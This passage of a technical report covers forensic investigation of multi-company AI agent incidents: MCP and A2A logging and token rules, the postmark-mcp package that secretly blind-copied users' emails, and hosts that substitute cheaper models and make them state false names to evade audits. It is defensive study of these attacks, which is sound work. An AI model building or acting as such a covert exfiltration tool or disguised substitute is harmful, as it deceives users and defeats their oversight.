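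The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly puts the sender's trace context in messages between agents. When a message arrives, the tool restores the context and records how the sending and the receipt are related. This is fairly easy with messages, because the tool controls both ends, but harder with shared data. Ordinary files and database entries have no standard place for a trace-id, so the writer has to add one and the reader's software has to look for it. The agents on the Artifactory server would have had little reason to do either.

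Links also can't show whether the data affected what the agent did. An agent that reads fifty files before placing an order might end up with fifty links, of which perhaps one explains the order. To find that one, an investigator would have to look at the agent's reasoning or replay the run without some of the files.

Where links are missing, the investigator can compare what an agent read with the storage system's log of who wrote it. OpenTelemetry's conventions include an attribute for the IDs of the documents an agent retrieved, which helps a little. But they recommend labeling the data source with the name the AI system uses for it rather than the storage system's own name, so two companies whose agents read the same database may record it under different names.

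*ExecWeave* proposes using evidence from the operating system, which doesn't depend on anyone passing on an ID. This evidence could show T that the midnight job had written the figure, but only T could collect it, because the job ran on T's machines.

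## What the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent put on record

The format of the messages that A, T and S exchange partly determines what they can log about one another. Two open protocols provide such formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. In the double order, A's purchasing agent could use MCP to get the stock level from T and A2A to order from S's sales agent.

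MCP's current revision is dated July 28, 2026. The release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though automated systems probably account for many of them. Google published A2A, now at version 1.0, in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, has more than 150 supporting organizations.

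### A stock query in MCP

In MCP's terms, A's software is the client and T runs the server. The stock query could look like this, with some technical headers left out:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.firm-t.example
Mcp-Name: get_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_stock",
    "arguments": { "part": "K-114" },
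    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "firm-a-purchasing", "version": "3.2"
      },
      "traceparent": "00-5c1f0e7ab2d94c3e8f6a1b7d20e4935c-a1f03b9d52c7e684-01"
    }
  }
}
```

T's reply repeats the ID and contains the answer:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
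  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "40" } ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) set out which of these fields are compulsory.

| Field | Status | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Required | Matches T's answer to A's question |
| `name` | Required | Shows which tool the agent called |
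| `arguments` | T defines them for each tool | Shows what the agent asked |
| `protocolVersion`, `clientCapabilities` | Required | Show which rules applied |
| `clientInfo`; `serverInfo` in the reply | Recommended | Show what software each side claimed to run |
| `traceparent` | Optional, but the format is fixed | Links T's span to A's trace |
| `content` | T decides what to put in it | Shows what the agent learned |
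| `lastModified`, attached to the content | Optional | Shows the age of the data |

The request ID only has to differ from the IDs of A's other unanswered requests. A can use 7 again a minute later, and another of T's customers can use it at the same moment, so a search of T's log for request 7 may return thousands of calls.

The `clientInfo` field gives a name and version but doesn't identify an agent instance. The protocol doesn't verify the field and advises against relying on it for security decisions. Messages have no standard field for the time they were sent, so A and T each have to record the time from their own clocks.

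T could have prevented the first mistake in the example by using the `lastModified` field, which is optional in MCP. If T had given midnight as the time of the last change, A's agent would have seen that the figure was ten hours old, and the transcript would have preserved this.

Until July 2026, a server could also assign a session ID, which the client sent with each request. T could have used this ID to group all the calls from one session in its log. The current revision removes sessions and treats each request independently. It also forbids servers from assuming that requests on the same connection belong together.

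A server that needs to connect several calls can return its own label, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This is more useful to investigators than a session ID in a header, because the label appears in A's transcript as well as the server's records. But T doesn't need one for a simple stock query.

The `traceparent` field gives trace context a standard place in Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages, including those that don't travel over HTTP. According to the MCP proposal that fixed the field's name, traces would break if one developer wrote `traceparent` and another wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. The July revision therefore reserves the short name, but it doesn't require A to send the field or T to store it.

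A gateway, a server that A or T places in the path of its traffic, may keep a third record. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to repeat the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header, where a gateway can read it without parsing the message body. T can also ask clients to copy selected arguments, such as the part number, into headers. T's server must reject a request whose headers and body differ, so the gateway's log should match what the server acted on. Because A's agent doesn't write that log, it is a useful check on the transcript.

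None of these records contains the tool's description, which A's agent read before it decided to call the tool. In Liu, Liu and Lu's experiment, the wording of a description strongly affected whether one model reused a valid key. T can change its descriptions at any time. It should then notify subscribed clients that its list of tools has changed, but the notice doesn't include what changed. A would need to save each list it received to keep a record of the descriptions.

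### Two requests for one operation

Suppose S offered ordering as an MCP tool instead of through an agent, and A's software stopped waiting after thirty seconds. If S was streaming its response, it must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. This could prevent the double order if S hadn't yet booked the first one. If it had, MCP provides no way to undo the booking, and S must not send any more messages about that request.

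Earlier revisions of the Model Context Protocol let clients resume some broken response streams and collect the missing messages, but the July revision removed this. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that loses the response stream must now send the request again under a new ID. S's log would then show two requests with different IDs and the same arguments, as it would for two genuine orders.

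MCP has no general idempotency key to distinguish a retry from a new request. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". S could add a key as an argument of its ordering tool, but A's agent would have to use it correctly.

Some repeated requests are part of normal operation. If S needs a delivery address, it can reply that it requires more input, and A then repeats the call with the address and a new ID. The second request contains a field called `inputResponses`, which identifies it as a continuation, but an investigator who only counts calls would record two orders.

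The error in A's transcript can also mislead. MCP distinguishes errors in the request from tool failures, but a timeout inside A's own software is neither and has no standard code. The specification calls for developers to make such local errors distinguishable from errors sent by the other side. If A's developers ignored this, someone reading the transcript could think that S had reported a failure when S had not replied at all.

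### Why MCP's logging feature is not an audit trail

MCP's logging feature lets a server send diagnostic messages to a client, such as a notice that a database connection failed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), T may send these messages only for requests in which A has asked for them. Even then, T doesn't have to send any, and A doesn't have to save them.

The messages must not contain credentials, information that identifies people, or internal details that could help an attacker. These rules are sensible for text sent between companies, but they also exclude much of what an investigator would want to know about T's side, including who was responsible for an action.

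The July revision deprecates the feature, which will remain in the specification for at least another year. The recommended alternatives are writing diagnostic messages to local output or using OpenTelemetry. According to the notes for the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python software kit, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." T can still keep excellent records, but A will not receive them through MCP.

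The Model Context Protocol's closest thing to an audit rule is a recommendation in its guidance on tools that clients log tool usage for audit purposes. It doesn't list the fields to record or say how long to keep the logs. The guidance requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but not to keep logs. A company can therefore run a server that complies with these rules and keep no record of its calls.

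The NSA lists limited audit logging among MCP's weaknesses, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The NSA's paper came out two months before the July revision. The standard name for trace context makes records easier to link, but it doesn't require anyone to keep them.

### Why T cannot pass on A's token

T may need another company's help to answer a query. Suppose T stopped making its midnight copy of the warehouse data and instead asked W, the company that runs A's warehouse, for each query. A's agent gives T an access token, and T's easiest option would be to forward it to W.

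The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a token it received from a client to a downstream service. Under MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it and use a separate token to query the downstream service. Otherwise, someone who stole a token from one service could use it at others. The downstream service might also trust a forwarded token, wrongly assuming that the server had checked it.

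The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding a token can hinder investigations, because W's log can show the wrong source when the request comes from T but the token belongs to A. With a separate token, W's log correctly shows T as the caller.

Because of the same rule, W can no longer tell from its log that the request came from A rather than another of T's customers, let alone which agent or employee was behind it. A's log ends at T. Only T handled both tokens, and MCP doesn't require it to record which incoming request led to which outgoing one. With more companies in the chain, an investigator has to trace the request through each one in turn, and if one company has deleted its records, the investigator may be unable to go further.

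Developers have often made the gap wider. *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) describes how the official MCP servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each took one fixed credential at startup. If several people's agents share such a server, all their requests reach the service behind it under the same account. The post attributes this design to the lack of a standard for passing on a user's identity and to MCP's ban on the obvious shortcut, rather than to carelessness. In May 2026, *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) pointed to a still-open request on MCP's public code repository for a way to exchange tokens on a user's behalf, and said companies were improvising.

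Such an exchange could restore the delegation chain, since W would receive a token that named both T and A's head of purchasing. But W would have to trust A's login server, which it might have no relationship with.

Trace context is an easier but weaker way to link the companies' records. T can send W the trace-id it received from A, so that the operations of all three companies share an identifier even though their tokens don't. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) says a call can then appear as a single tree of spans, from the agent's software through the server to whatever the server calls. The tree is complete only if one monitoring system receives every company's spans, and even then the trace-id doesn't prove to W that A authorized anything.

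### The order as an A2A task

MCP treats T as a tool that returns an answer. A2A is meant for work that the other side's agent carries out itself, perhaps over several messages. Based on a sample call from the Agentic AI Foundation, A's order could look like this:

```
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-501",
    "parts": [ { "text": "Order 500 units of part K-114" } ]
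  }
}
```

A chooses the message ID. S's agent opens a task with an ID of its own and assigns the task to a context, which groups the tasks that belong to one conversation. The double order might leave these identifiers:

| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID, chosen by A | msg-501 | msg-502 |
| Task ID, assigned by S | task-31 | task-32 |
| Context ID | ctx-9 | ctx-9 if A sends it again; otherwise perhaps a new one |
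| What A received | Nothing before the timeout | The task ID and a confirmation |

If A's software had kept msg-501 when it resent the order, S could have used the ID like an idempotency key and recognized the repeat. In the example, the software gives each attempt a new ID, so S cannot do this.

A2A gives A a better way to check before it resends. Version 1.0 added the ListTasks operation, which the foundation's sample uses to request all tasks in one context that S's agent is still working on. This addresses much of the problem Li describes, because a slow order would appear as work in progress rather than be missing from a list of completed orders. But A would need the context ID from an earlier exchange, since it never received a reply to msg-501. The check would also fail if the order had not yet reached S's agent or if the agent created the task late.

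A could also have asked S to stream its updates. A would then probably have received the task ID within the thirty seconds and could have used it to ask about task-31.

The same operations also help after an incident. An investigator at A who has the necessary access could list the tasks in ctx-9, find task-31 and request its message history without waiting for S's lawyers to search S's logs. This works only while S keeps its tasks, and only if both orders belong to the context that the investigator searches. The history is S's version of the exchange, so A should compare it with its own transcript. A query returns only the task's current state, so A can establish when the state changed only if it saved earlier replies or updates.

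### What an Agent Card proves

Before A's agent can order from S's, it needs to know where to send the message and how to log in. S publishes this information in an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on S's website. The card can also list optional features that S's agent supports, such as streaming.

S can sign the card. The signing software puts the file into a standard form, so that differences in layout don't affect the signature, and then signs it with S's private key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide on a gateway vendor's site, explains that a signature can show who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. Signing is optional, and clients are advised, but not required, to verify signatures.

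The signature covers the card but not the agent's later messages, so it can't prove that S's agent confirmed either order. It also doesn't prove that the card's contents are true or identify which instance of the agent replied. To sign orders or confirmations, the companies would need something like the HTTP signatures described earlier.

A saved card can still settle some disputes. If S's card offered streaming on the day of the order and A's software didn't use it, that is relevant to who could have prevented the second order. S may have replaced the card by the time anyone investigates, but if A had saved the signed card with its transcript, S could hardly deny publishing it.

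The card can also list extensions, which add rules to the basic protocol. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a field that marks an extension as required, meaning the client must understand and follow it. S could require an extension that puts a purchase number on every order. S could then spot duplicate orders in its own records by their shared number, provided A's software reused the number when it retried.

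### Hidden by design

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" as one of its principles. Under this principle, agents work together based on what they declare and exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

This lets A and S connect agents built on entirely different software. It also lets S's agent negotiate a price without revealing the lowest one it would accept, which might appear in its reasoning. Few suppliers would use a protocol that gave customers access to such information.

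The A2A record therefore shows an investigator what S's agent answered but not how it reached the answer. From the two tasks and their messages, the investigator could establish that S confirmed both orders, but not whether the agent noticed that the second resembled the first, whether a fresh instance handled the second order, or whether S's instructions told the agent to accept every order from a known customer. Each of these would require a different fix. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' written reasoning was the main evidence about their aims, and the victim had none of it.

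Under the principle, agents need not share their reasoning. S can still keep transcripts and release them after an incident, but A would have to secure this by contract. MCP has a similar limit, since a server may use its own language model to answer a call and A would see only the result.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the service Postmark, was secretly copying its users' emails to an outsider. Postmark had not published the server. Earlier versions had worked normally, but an update added a line of code that put an extra address in the blind-copy field of every message.

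The package ran on the user's own machine and sent the emails with the user's Postmark credentials. The evidence was therefore spread out as follows:

| Record | Who could hold it | Would it show the extra address? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call in the agent's transcript | The user's company | No, because the package added the address afterward |
| The tool's result | The user's company | Not if the package reported only that the email had been sent |
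| The package's code | The user's company; npm, the registry that distributed it | Yes, if someone kept the malicious version |
| The log of sent emails | Postmark, and the user through their account | Yes, if it lists blind-copy recipients |

A company that followed MCP's advice to log tool usage would have kept a complete and accurate record of the agent's request, but found nothing wrong in it. MCP also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call to prevent accidental data leaks. The inputs here were harmless, so a careful user would have approved them.

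The July 2026 changes would not have helped much. Trace context could have linked the agent's call to the package's work, but the package would have written its own spans and could have left out the extra recipient. The recommended `serverInfo` field could have shown when the version changed, if the attacker had reported it truthfully. A file recording which version the company had installed would be better evidence.

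MCP's security guidance recommends limiting what locally installed servers can reach on the network. This is good general advice, but it would not have blocked the stolen copies, which left through the same connection to Postmark that the package needed to do its job. Each request looked to Postmark like a customer adding one more recipient to an email, much as the Drift intruder had looked to Salesforce like an approved application.

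An investigator could detect the theft by comparing the recipients the agent specified with those Postmark recorded, matching emails by time, subject and main recipient. The date of the first email with an unexplained address would be the latest possible date for the malicious update. The user's company could do this without the attacker's cooperation because it controlled the Postmark account. If the tool had run on another company's servers under that company's own account, the comparison would have required records the user had no right to see.

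## Finding out which model served a request

Firm A's transcript records which model its agent requested, but the router R determined where each request went. If a different model answered, A may be investigating the wrong one. The difference can matter even between sibling models, as the *RetryBench* experiment showed. Before investigators replay the double order or ask a developer about its model's behavior, they need to know which model proposed the second order.

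### Why another model may answer

Providers typically offer version-pinned model names, which should always lead to the same version, but many also offer *aliases*, which move to a new version when the provider releases one. If A's software used an alias, its requests in March and October may have reached different versions even though A changed nothing.

Requests may also go through a router, which can choose a host by price or speed. If that host is down, the router can switch to another host or, where the customer's settings allow, to another model. OpenRouter, a widely used router, connects customers to more than 500 models and more than 60 providers, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A busy host might also reroute requests to a less busy variant of the same model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and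 colleagues, 2025).

Many hosts save memory by running a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) with fewer bits. A good copy behaves almost like the original, but customers can't assume they are getting a good one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version, by a coarse measure of how the model called tools. A dishonest host can also run a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one.

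### Names and identifiers in a response

A response from R may contain several fields that help to identify the model, though not every router or host provides all of them.

| Field | What it tells A | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Which model supposedly answered | The host, or R if it rewrites the field |
| Host name | Where R sent the request | R |
| Generation identifier | Which entry to ask for in R's or the host's records | Whoever issued it |
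| System fingerprint | Which configuration the host was using, as a code | The host |

The generation identifier is probably the most useful of these after an incident because it refers to a single request. It contains no information about the model, but A can use it to ask R which host it chose and whether it fell back to another. A system fingerprint is useful mainly when it changes. If A's agent received one fingerprint before the first order and another before the second, A has a reason to ask the host what changed.

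None of these fields is independent evidence of which model ran. A host that secretly runs a cheaper model can put the advertised name in every response, and R would unknowingly copy the false name into its own records. Telemetry doesn't help either, because A's software copies the model name from the same field.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

An honest provider may also not know that something is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Two other bugs overlapped with this one.

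| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | The misrouting begins and affects about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| August 25 and 26 | Anthropic deploys changes that introduce two bugs in how its servers generate text |
| August 29 | A routine change in load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, the misrouting affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a fix for the routing |
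| September 16 to 18 | The fix reaches the last platforms |

It took Anthropic 30 days to deploy a fix. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load balancing change.

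Privacy rules slowed the engineers further. Anthropic limits how and when they can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Deployers such as A would normally want these limits, because their agents' prompts may contain confidential information. Engineers can read a conversation that a customer attaches to a report of a bad response, but the customer has to notice the bad response first.

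As far as the postmortem shows, the requested model answered every time, so a correct model name would not have revealed the fault. Knowing which platform hosted the model would have been more useful. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An investigator who knew that an agent had reached Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI could nearly rule out this bug.

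The average rates understate the risk for some users. Routing was "sticky", so after one request reached the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. An agent that sends dozens of requests in one run could therefore have spent most of the run on a misconfigured server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The postmortem includes no way for customers to check whether their own requests were misrouted.

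Even Anthropic could not be sure which models one of the other bugs had affected. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools changed the behavior. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

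### Comparing two sets of samples

Outsiders can test an endpoint (the address at which a host offers a model) without the host's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several completions from each, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

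Their test measures the distance between the two distributions with the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It needs a way to score how similar two completions are, and Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The idea is that if the endpoint runs the same model, a completion from the endpoint should resemble one from the trusted copy as much as two completions from the same source resemble each other. Let p and p′ be completions from the trusted copy, q and q′ completions from the endpoint, and k the similarity score. Then

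MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)],

where E is the average over many pairs that answer the same prompt.

Suppose two completions from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 30, and one from the trusted copy and one from the endpoint match at only 15. The discrepancy is 20 + 30 − 2 × 15 = 20. If all three averages were 20, it would be zero. To check whether the discrepancy could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly split all the completions into two random groups and recalculate it. If the original discrepancy is larger than almost all of those from the random splits, the endpoint probably differs from the trusted copy.

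In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it usually detected a quantized or watermarked model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

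Such a difference doesn't prove that a host swapped the model, because quantization or an error in the sampling software can also cause one. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that none of the companies knew of the work before publication.

### Audits since 2025

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues mixed responses from a model with responses from a quantized copy of it. When 20% came from the copy, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A host can also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, since a hidden instruction can make it give a false name.

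Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of them with eight models each. Their main method, LLMmap, sends prepared questions and compares the answers with a database of answers from known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

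They also tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches. But four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller probably wouldn't save money by making that switch. Some of these cases may be ordinary routing mistakes or errors by LLMmap, which has more trouble telling closely related models apart. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that a match supports an identification but does not prove it or show intent.

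A correct match can also be misleading. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect occasional substitution in spite of differences between honest hosts, which may use different sampling settings or add their own instructions. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each response from the endpoint:

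z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at the token in position t, Hₜ is its expected value under the model, and σₜ² is its variance. An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all responses together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) until the scores center on zero. If the host has substituted another model, some responses will still have unusually high scores. The auditor counts the responses that score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than an honest host's settings would produce.

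The company tested the method on 26 endpoints that it considered honest and on mixtures it made from real responses. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the method wrongly flagged each honest endpoint in at most 7% of simulated audits. When 10% of the responses came from a substitute, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. Two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, detected nothing when 10% of responses were substituted, though the company had adapted them for the comparison.

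With ordinary user settings, however, the method never detected a 10% share of the previous Qwen version when the responses came from the developer's own platform, but detected it 69% of the time when they came from another provider. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### From an endpoint to one request

These tests show how an endpoint behaves when it is tested, but A wants to know about one past request. Suppose an audit a month after the double order shows that R's host substitutes a cheaper model in 10% of requests. If the host behaved the same way on the day of the order, there is a 10% chance that the cheaper model proposed the second order. If the host passes the audit, it may still have used another model on that day. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own checks.

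Regular monitoring can at least show whether an endpoint changed around the time of an incident. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens and looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, another host. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter return.

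For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the output text in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter which one it outputs. They tried this on 131 endpoints.

If A had monitored its endpoint in this way and found no change between September and November, a lasting replacement of the model in October would be unlikely. But hourly checks would probably miss a single fallback during a busy minute. R might also have sent the checks to a different host from the one that served the agent. And these methods can't tell whether a change came from a new model or from new software or hardware.

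### Evidence about a past request

To settle which model proposed the second order, A would need evidence linked to that specific response.

| Evidence | What it could show | What A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The host claimed that a certain model produced this text | The signature, saved with the exact text |
| Hardware attestation | Approved software produced this text with certain weights | A certificate for this response |
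| Re-scored output | How well the text fits each candidate model | The full input and output, the settings and ideally the random seed |

#### Signed responses

A signature takes little computation to produce and would keep the host from later denying what it had claimed. Signatures can also work when a response passes through a router. *AEX* (2026) proposes that each intermediary sign any change it makes, so that A could follow the response back through R to the host. But as *AEX* acknowledges, this doesn't prove which weights the host used, since a dishonest host could sign a false model name.

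Existing signatures may not help outsiders. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its own service can recognize them when a customer sends them back. The scheme isn't designed to let a third party verify where a block came from.

#### Hardware attestation

Attestation provides evidence from the hardware of which model ran, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the host's word. The host runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that even the host's staff can't alter unnoticed. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes that a security chip sign a certificate for every response, containing the time and digests of the query, the response and the model's weights. An auditor would check that the chip's key is genuine, the signature is valid, the machine was running approved software, the weights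 match the developer's published digest, and the stored response matches its digest in the certificate.

This is the strongest evidence of the three, and producing it appears to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics processor with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to return the first token. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown may be different for larger models that run on many processors.

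The main obstacle is that the host has to offer attestation, and a host that substitutes models has no reason to. The developer also has to publish a digest of the model's weights, and everyone has to trust the hardware manufacturer. If R reformats the response, A's copy no longer matches the certificate unless R also passes on the original. The certificate would also not have exposed Anthropic's misrouting unless it covered the server's configuration.

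A mathematical proof that the computation was correct would remove the need to trust the hardware, but producing one takes far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 100-token order would take about three days.

#### Re-scoring stored outputs

Re-scoring is the only one of the three that A might be able to do without arranging anything with the host beforehand. An investigator runs the stored prompt and response through each candidate model to calculate how probable the response is under that model. Suppose an audit suggests that a substitute answers 10% of requests, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the advertised model. If the stored response is 100 times as probable under the substitute, the odds become 100 to 9 in favor of the substitute, a probability of about 92%.

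This works best when the candidates differ a lot, but a model and its quantized copy assign almost the same probabilities. To separate them, Karvonen and colleagues use the random seed. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each option and taking the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. The investigator then compares the best total with that of the token in the record:

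δ = (score + T × noise of the best token) − (score + T × noise of the recorded token),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the candidate model gives "500" a score of 4.0 and "200" a score of 3.5, the noise is 0.2 and 0.3, and T is 1. "500" wins by 4.2 to 3.8. If the stored order says 500, δ is 0, and if it says 200, δ is 0.4. One small difference may come from rounding, which is also why simply rerunning the request is unreliable, but many differences suggest that the host used other weights or settings.

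In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the host was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from its 4-bit copy almost every time. The check also takes little computing time, because a model can process existing text several times faster than it can write new text. An order for 500 units is much shorter than 300 tokens, but the investigator could combine several steps of the agent's run, provided R sent them all to the same host.

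A would also need the seed, unless the temperature was zero, and hosts don't necessarily accept or record one. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the seed, the software and the type of processor in advance, so that a rerun gives exactly the same text. The host signs a receipt with digests of the request and the output. Fixing the setup makes the comparison simple, but it limits R to hosts with the same setup.

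For closed models, only the developer or a host with access to the weights can re-score a response, and either may be a party to the dispute. Some services return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so A doesn't have all the tokens the model produced. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify models from these summaries, because outside auditors usually can't access internal logs.

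Even if the investigator has the weights, re-scoring can rank only the candidates they thought to include. It also depends on A's stored text being genuine. If R kept its own copy of the prompts and responses, comparing the two copies would show whether A had changed anything.

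## Putting events from different clocks in order

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit parts of the northeastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. The cascade began at 16:05:57 Eastern time, when a high-voltage line in Ohio belonging to the utility FirstEnergy disconnected. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Each failure pushed power onto other equipment, so investigators had to establish the order of events before they could work out which ones caused others.

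The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) counts more than 800 events, most of them between 16:06 and 16:12. The records came from many companies whose clocks disagreed. According to an early account by Modern Power Systems, some companies had not set their clocks to the national time standard, and some recording computers had fallen behind. If a clock is 20 seconds slow, adding 20 seconds to every time corrects the whole record. But a computer with a backlog stamps each event when it processes it, so its error changes with the load and is probably largest in the busiest minutes, which matter most to investigators.

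Recordings of phone calls between control rooms had larger errors. The investigators moved one recording from the utility AEP forward by an hour, and recordings from MISO, which coordinated part of the Midwestern grid, by 53 minutes. The hour is probably the difference between standard and daylight time. If MISO's recorder was also on standard time, it was running about seven minutes fast. In handwritten or typed logs, operators may make entries later than the times they note. This may have happened in FirstEnergy's logs, according to which one operator knew at 14:14 that the alarm system had failed and another learned of it only at 15:45.

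### Eight months of corrections

To check the timestamps, the investigators used the grid as a common reference. When a major line or power plant disconnects, the power flow, voltage and frequency change over a wide area. Disturbance recorders, including those of the Ontario company Hydro One, had captured these changes, and the investigators tried to link each reported event to one of them. They also ran a computer simulation of the blackout, and corrected the sequence where the simulation or new data from the companies exposed a mistake in the first reports.

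Putting the events of the August 2003 blackout in order took much longer than people had expected. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Millions of Paths to Blackout* reported that a timeline in milliseconds was one of the first tasks and that a final report would probably take several weeks. The first public timeline, the U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), appeared 29 days after the blackout. It focused on large power plants and lines of at least 230 kilovolts, and it was not meant to explain how the events were connected. The final report came out in April 2004, nearly eight months after the blackout. Sequencing was only part of that work, but most of the other analysis depended on it.

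Some of the order remains unknown. Plant owners reported when their generators had "tripped", but it was often unclear whether they meant the moment a generator detected a problem or the moment it stopped supplying power, which could be several seconds later. Better clocks would not have resolved this ambiguity. Lines across Michigan disconnected, and Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, in less than three seconds, so an uncertainty of several seconds can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Dagle (2006) observes in *Postmortem analysis of power grid blackouts* that investigators work better and faster the more they know about the limits of each data source.

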